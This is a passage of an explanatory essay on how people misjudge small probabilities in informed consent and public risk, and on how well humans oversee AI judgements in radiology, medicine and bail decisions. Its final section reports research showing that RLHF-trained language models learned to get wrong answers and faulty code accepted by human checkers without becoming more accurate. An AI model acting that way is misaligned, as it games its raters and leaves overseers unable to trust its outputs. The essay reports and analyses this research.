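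People may also seem to ignore a small probability because they don't believe it. Suppose a leaflet puts the risk of a serious side effect at 1 in 10,000. A patient thinks there is a 95% chance that this is right, and a 5% chance that the manufacturer has missed or hidden something and the true risk is 1 in 100. The patient's own probability should be

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700, which is six times the stated risk. Most of it comes from the patient's doubts about the leaflet. When a stated risk is this close to zero, an error can't lower it by much but can raise it a great deal.

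Distrust can also make people discount a small chance of a benefit. Someone who hears that an experimental drug has a 1.5% chance of curing them may suspect that the researchers are too optimistic and halve the figure. To justify this, they need a reason to think the figure is too high, because imprecision alone doesn't lower the best estimate. If the true chance is as likely to be 0.5% as 2.5%, for example, the best estimate is still 1.5%.

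A doctor can distinguish fear from distrust by asking patients how likely they think the harm is. Patients who neglect the odds may accept the leaflet's figure of 1 in 10,000 and still refuse the drug, while those who distrust the leaflet will give a higher figure. Repeating the number more clearly won't persuade the distrustful patients. They need evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the drug, because merely disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off.

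### Does poor judgement make consent invalid?

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that people understand so little about trials that the ethical basis for experimenting on them is in serious doubt. Applied to probabilities, the argument goes like this:

1. Consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to.
2. To understand a risky treatment, people have to know how likely its outcomes are.
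3. Many people don't know this, even after reading a consent form.
4. Many people's consent is therefore invalid.

The third step depends on the consent form, as the experiments with simpler forms show. The second step is doubtful because a mistaken probability matters only if it changes the decision, so people need to be more accurate when the decision is close. Suppose an operation has a 1% risk of a serious complication, and a patient thinks the risk is 5%. If the patient would accept any risk below 10%, the mistake makes no difference. If they would accept only risks below 3%, it leads them to refuse an operation they would otherwise want.

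If misjudging a risk makes consent invalid, it should make a refusal invalid too. Someone else, usually a doctor, would then have to decide in both cases. Doctors know more than their patients, but they can also misjudge probabilities badly, as they did in the pneumonia study.

One answer is that consent requires only a basic grasp of the treatment. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that researchers should aim for participants to understand a trial well, but that consent can be valid without good understanding. On a view like this, patients might need to know what the doctor will do, what serious harm could result, whether that harm is common or rare, and what else they could choose. Someone who confuses a 1% risk with a 2% risk would easily meet this standard.

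This is a good defence against most errors about probability, but it doesn't help people who misunderstand the trial they have joined. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, a health worker recalls patients who agreed to enter a trial and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?" They had agreed to let a doctor choose their treatment, but it would be assigned at random. If Tam and colleagues' average is right, nearly half of trial participants don't understand random allocation, and their consent would be in doubt even by a modest standard of understanding.

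### Consent that rests on trust

In their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that consent is a way of waiving a protection that people normally have, such as the protection against being cut open. On this view, patients need honest information that they can follow and good reasons to trust the person who provides it, but they don't need to know everything the surgeon knows.

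English and Scottish law allows for such trust. The UK Supreme Court accepted that some patients would rather not hear about the risks, and that doctors don't have to discuss risks with patients who make this clear. In emergencies, patients may have little choice but to trust. *Clinical research for life-threatening illnesses requiring emergency hospitalisation*, a review of interviews with patients and their carers, found that trust in researchers was "sometimes an acceptable alternative to understanding".

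But the trust has to be well placed. Patients have good reason to accept a risk estimate from a surgeon who has done an operation 500 times and publishes the results. Researchers testing a new drug have no such record, because they are running the trial to find out whether the drug works. They also want to learn something that will help future patients, which is a separate aim from the patient's health.

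The cancer patients in the study of trusting relationships show how trust can go wrong. One patient remembered hearing that a computer would make a random selection, but still expected it to take their symptoms into account and pick a suitable treatment. The doctors may well have deserved the patients' trust, but patients were relying on them to make a choice that the doctors were not going to make. People can trust someone instead of knowing the exact odds, but they still have to know what they are trusting that person to do.

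Trusting an adviser also works better for probabilities than for values. Nadine Montgomery could reasonably have relied on Dr McLellan to estimate the risks of each kind of birth. But according to the UK Supreme Court's summary, Lady Hale considered it a value judgement when the doctor said that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Patients are entitled to make that judgement for themselves.

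### When to override a choice

A third answer is that people who judge risks badly sometimes need protection from their own choices. Regulators already keep dangerous drugs off the market, and ethics committees reject some trials before anyone can volunteer. Such rules also restrict people who understand the risks, so they are easiest to defend when hardly any well-informed person would want the options they remove.

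Overriding one person's decision is harder to justify. Bernheim and colleagues, who studied how to detect choices that people would improve if they reasoned perfectly, note that classical liberalism demands a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a free choice. When deciding whether to overrule someone, wrongly condemning a good choice is worse than missing a bad one.

Base rates make that standard hard to meet. Suppose 100 patients refuse an operation, and 10 of them are making a mistake by their own standards. A test identifies 8 of these 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. If doctors override every flagged refusal, they will override 17 and be wrong about 9 of them. No test this accurate is available, and the three methods in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments disagreed about which choices were mistakes.

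The strongest evidence for overriding a choice is a specific misunderstanding, such as a patient's belief that a drug contains something it doesn't. But the obvious response is to explain the mistake, and if the patient then understands, there is no longer a case for force. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill allowed a passer-by to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time for a warning. If collapse was a danger but not a certainty, as with most medical risks, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the person and let them decide.

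A patient who knows that a risk is 1 in 10,000 but still refuses treatment out of dread is a harder case. This may be probability neglect, but the dread itself is also bad for the patient, who might spend months worrying about a harm that never comes. A doctor can argue with the patient but can hardly prove that the patient's goals are wrong.

A compulsory delay is easier to defend when a mistake would be serious and permanent and the decision can wait. It gives people who have misunderstood time to discover their mistake, and its only drawback for those who have chosen well is the wait.

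### Risks that nobody can refuse alone

A patient can refuse an operation, but people who live near a chemical plant can't refuse its fumes without moving house. If every neighbour had a veto, hardly any plants would open. Governments therefore decide on everyone's behalf and answer to the public through elections and inquiries.

Public fear then also affects risks that other people bear. Sunstein argues that when people neglect how unlikely a harm is, governments should generally inform them instead of giving in to the fear. But if information doesn't help, he thinks governments should act as long as the benefits outweigh the costs, because fear is itself a harm and can cause other harms.

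Informing the public is harder when experts disagree. Suppose 10 million people will breathe in a new industrial chemical. Most experts put each person's risk of dying from it at 1 in a million, while a minority put it at 1 in 10,000. The majority's estimate implies 10 deaths and the minority's implies 1,000.

| Chance that the minority is right | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 109 |
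| 50% | 505 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

A government that thinks the minority has only a 10% chance of being right should still expect about 11 times as many deaths as the majority does. Publishing only the majority's figure would therefore mislead people, even if that figure is probably correct. The Montgomery ruling covers healthcare, not chemical plants, but its test is a sensible guide here because the disagreement would matter to a reasonable person. If people later discover that officials concealed the disagreement, they will have good reason to distrust the next small probability officials announce.

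Waiting for the experts to agree may not work. Superforecasters and specialists, for example, still disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Trial participants can accept uncertain risks partly because they are free to withdraw. A government can offer the public something similar by licensing the chemical for five years, publishing health records as they come in, and announcing in advance how many illnesses would end the licence. This protects people only if the harm appears early enough and stops when the exposure does. If the first clear sign of danger would be an irreversible disaster, withdrawing would come too late, so the government needs a much stronger case before it licenses the chemical.

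## How well people oversee the judgements of machines

Informed consent relies on people to judge a risk before they accept it. Similarly, rules about AI often require someone to check a machine's answer and overrule it when it is wrong. Doctors sign off computer readings of scans, and bail judges see a computed risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Both have to judge how likely the machine is to be wrong in each case.

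### What a human check can add

A person may have private information, meaning relevant information that the machine lacks. For example, an algorithm may detect a shadow on a chest X-ray, but the radiologist may also know that the patient has a persistent cough, which makes pneumonia more likely. Even without extra information, a person can correct the machine's errors if their own errors are different. A person can also be accountable for the decision, by explaining it to the people it affects and answering for it if it goes wrong.

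Correcting a machine's errors is hard when the machine is more accurate than the person overseeing it. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated. On average they will disagree in 26 cases, and the doctor will be right in only 8 of those. If the doctor overrules the AI every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to overrule it mainly in those 8 cases.

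People can oversee a machine's judgements badly by giving its output too much weight compared with their own information, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call automation neglect.

### An AI that was better than most radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists used an AI to read chest X-rays of past patients. The researchers showed them the X-rays alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each possible condition, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

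The AI, CheXpert, is a 2019 design that its developers trained on 224,316 X-rays. It used no clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of all answers by their agreement with the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of the AI's probabilities and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. They did take the AI into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful private information.

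The radiologists' unfamiliarity with the AI doesn't easily explain the result. Before starting, they read how its accuracy compared with that of other radiologists and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a probability close to zero and did harm when it gave one in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate.

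### How more information can make a judgement worse

Someone who follows Bayes' rule never expects to do worse with more information. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Grether's equation, which in terms of odds is

final odds = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^b

Both weights should be 1, but the researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

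Underweighting wastes information but doesn't make anyone worse off. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI detects something new with a likelihood ratio of 8. The probability should rise to 67%. With b = 0.26 and full weight on the radiologist's own odds, it rises only to 30%. The estimate still moves towards the correct figure without passing it, so any resulting change in the radiologist's decision is for the better.

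Counting the same evidence twice can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on a scan and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it. An AI analyses the same shadow and also estimates 30%. If neither has any other information, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 30%. But compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's estimate looks like new evidence of disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9.

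| How the radiologist treats the AI's 30% | Final probability | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|
| As a repeat of their own evidence (correct) | 30% | No |
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 62% | Yes |
| As independent evidence, with a weight of 0.26 | 38% | Yes |

The last column assumes that a missed condition is twice as bad as a false alarm, which is roughly how the radiologists behaved. Follow-up is then worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above one third. Giving the AI little weight limits the harm from double-counting here, but the radiologist still makes a worse decision than they would have made alone.

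Double-counting can move an estimate in the wrong direction. If the radiologist had said 60%, an AI figure of 30% for the same shadow should usually lower that estimate, but a radiologist who compares the 30% with the 10% base rate will raise it. Radiologists in the experiment raised their probabilities, on average, when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

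The researchers sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's output as independent evidence. Error here means the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is scored as 0% or 100%.

| Effect of treating the AI's output as independent | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
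| Moves it the right way, but further than it should | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

These changes almost exactly cancel out, which is why the average is zero. The evidence for double-counting is indirect, because nobody can observe what a radiologist took from an X-ray. The researchers inferred double-counting from which of three models fitted the data best, using a method they had not registered in advance.

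### Why the authors keep people and the AI apart

If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best system would leave clear cases to the AI and give radiologists its output for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found little use for giving real radiologists the AI's output. When the AI's probability was close to zero, its output improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone was more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its output. Radiologists who saw the output also took about 4% longer.

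The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to the roughly $10 it costs to have a radiologist read an X-ray. For cloudy areas on the lung, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. Even if a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should decide only about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

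These percentages probably don't apply to current systems. A better AI than the 2019 one would leave fewer cases in which a radiologist alone does better, and one that explained its reading might be easier to combine with the radiologist's own reading. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew that the AI had passed them only the difficult cases. The mistakes in combining evidence are more likely to carry over, since they come from the people.

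### The same evidence with a different label

A Danish experiment tested both mistakes more directly. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 family doctors written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated again. For some doctors the result came from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and for others from a hypothetical AI that used the patient's medical records.

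The researchers told both groups of doctors that the test, whether an AI or a dipstick, detected 80% of infections and correctly gave a negative result for 60% of patients without one. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/40, or 2, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or 1/3. The doctors should have responded identically to both tests, but they moved their estimates by an average of about 11 percentage points for the AI and 18 for the dipstick, or 41% less for the AI.

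The table applies the doctors' average responses to someone who starts at 50%.

| Result | Correct probability | After the dipstick | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Most of the difference is in the negative results. Medical training teaches doctors that a negative dipstick is good evidence against an infection, but the doctors had no such rule for the AI and treated its positive and negative results as equally strong. They were 15 percentage points less likely to cancel a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

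About a third of the doctors who saw the AI largely ignored it, compared with 7% for the dipstick. Those who ignored it tended to work in clinics that used less technology, and more often said they distrusted the AI or couldn't see how it worked. Their prescribing records were no better or worse than other doctors'.

This looks like algorithm aversion, but the dipstick was familiar as well as read by a human. People might have shown some of the same caution towards a new laboratory test that didn't use AI.

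To test for double-counting, the researchers then showed doctors an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. They told some doctors that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and told the others that it hadn't. Someone following Bayes' rule would have changed their estimate by about 7 points less in the first group. The doctors changed theirs by almost the same amount in both groups, even though every screen included a reminder. In one set of low-risk cases, they prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when a positive AI result came with a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used.

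More than three quarters of the doctors still thought it was important to see the dipstick separately. Showing people what went into an AI's answer helps them check it, but also gives them more chances to count the same evidence twice.

### Learning to trust, or ceasing to check

The Danish doctors had no chance to see how the AI performed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system through several years of using an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. They analysed 117,063 scans from before and after the AI was introduced. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%.

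The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. The rejection rate doesn't show which. Suppose 10 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and a careful radiologist and a careless one each reject 10. The careful one rejects exactly the false alarms, while the careless one chooses at random and, on average, dismisses nine real clots and accepts nine false alarms.

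Some other figures are reassuring. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI arrived, and death rates hardly changed. Accepting many false alarms should have raised the share of scans with a diagnosis. But the AI flagged only 11% of scans, so the fall in rejections would have raised that share by only about two percentage points, which would be hard to detect because the monthly share varied between 7% and 14%. By the fifth year the most sceptical radiologists were again rejecting about half of the AI's flags, so deference did not keep growing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open.

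Researchers can test for automation bias by giving people wrong answers on purpose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experienced radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, but still did badly. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

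These results are consistent with the evidence of automation neglect. A person who always moves a third of the way towards the AI's answer gives too little weight to its correct answers and too much to its wrong ones. Telling people to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, fixes one of these errors and worsens the other.

Telling people how accurate they and the AI are may not be enough either. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to diagnose prostate cancer from scans and checked their answers against biopsies. With the AI's help, the radiologists did better than they had alone, but worse than the AI. After seeing their own scores and the AI's, they did not improve significantly on a further set of scans, though eight people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A majority vote of the AI-assisted radiologists could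 beat the AI, which suggests that their errors partly cancelled out.

A hospital could test whether its staff still check the AI's readings by occasionally adding an old scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI reading. Airports similarly project images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models. The figures are differences measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

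| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review, mostly older AI | 2026 review, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but in these experiments the better of the two deciding alone would have been more accurate, on average, than the two together. An organisation can let the better one decide alone only if it knows in advance which one is better.

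In the 2024 review, the combination beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

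People who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI had made a mistake. People judging hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. This is a problem for human oversight in general, because as AI systems improve, there will be more tasks on which people can't tell when the AI is wrong.

The evidence for an average loss is uneven. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022–23. The 2026 review found a loss again, but only 171 of its 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and its authors checked only small samples of the agents' work. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task, perhaps because they didn't need to merge two opinions, though those experiments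 may also have differed in other ways.

Doctors have had similar trouble with language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

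### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges in many American courts see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released, but the judge makes the decision. Most of these scores come from simple statistical formulas. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether judges in one large city improved on the score when they overruled it.

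Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate these outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look worse.

Overruling the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

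The successful judges seem to have made better use of private information. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on characteristics such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail. A ban on overruling would improve most of these judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

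Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) likewise found, in preliminary results from a randomised trial, that giving a judge the score had little overall effect.

Recommendations can also affect judges by changing who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on official advice has less to fear if it goes wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before an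 election, with little change in the rate of misconduct. Accountability can therefore lead people to choose the decision that is easiest to defend, which may be no more accurate.

### Rules that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they don't reliably spot an algorithm's errors or know when to overrule it. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

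Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review its case. A court in the bail study's city would struggle to pass this test unless it could identify the one in ten judges who improve on the algorithm.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

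These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until as late as August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism, because it places duties on designers instead of just telling someone to pay attention. But it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch, and it names automation bias without mentioning automation neglect, which was the more common mistake among the radiologists and the Danish doctors. Better information may not prevent either mistake, since the Danish doctors knew exactly how accurate the AI was and still misread its negative results.

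Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately when an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. The second check adds little if both people see the AI's answer first and make the same mistake.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend human oversight on grounds besides accuracy. They point out that a person may be there to give reasons, to treat someone with dignity, to slow a process down or to take over when a system fails. They argue that lawmakers should say which of these they want, because each requires different skills and working conditions. A defendant may reasonably want to be heard by a judge even if the judge predicts no better than a formula.

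This is a good reply to the idea that inaccurate overseers are useless, but it doesn't justify relying on them to catch errors. Someone whose job is to give reasons also needs the power to change the decision. Otherwise they become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could hardly control.

### When human ratings train the AI

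People also judge AI outputs before anyone uses the system. In a common method of training language models, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. A radiologist who misjudges an AI's reading affects one patient, but if many raters make the same mistake, training builds it into the model.

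Suppose raters approve every correct answer, 30% of wrong answers written plainly, and 60% of wrong answers written persuasively.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Wrong answers that raters approve | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 12% | 72% |
| Persuasive | 50% | 30% | 80% |

Training on approval favours the persuasive version, although it is right less often. This can happen even with careful raters if one style fools them more easily than the other.

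In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well people catch a language model's errors before and after it is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had between 3 and 10 minutes to check each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 24 percentage points for questions about long texts, and the share of faulty computer programs they accepted by 18 points.

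Developers don't have to rely on human raters when a computer can check the answer, as it can for many programs and mathematical proofs. For a medical opinion or a long-range forecast, they still depend on raters who may be less accurate than the model they are rating. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a weakness that the raters share.
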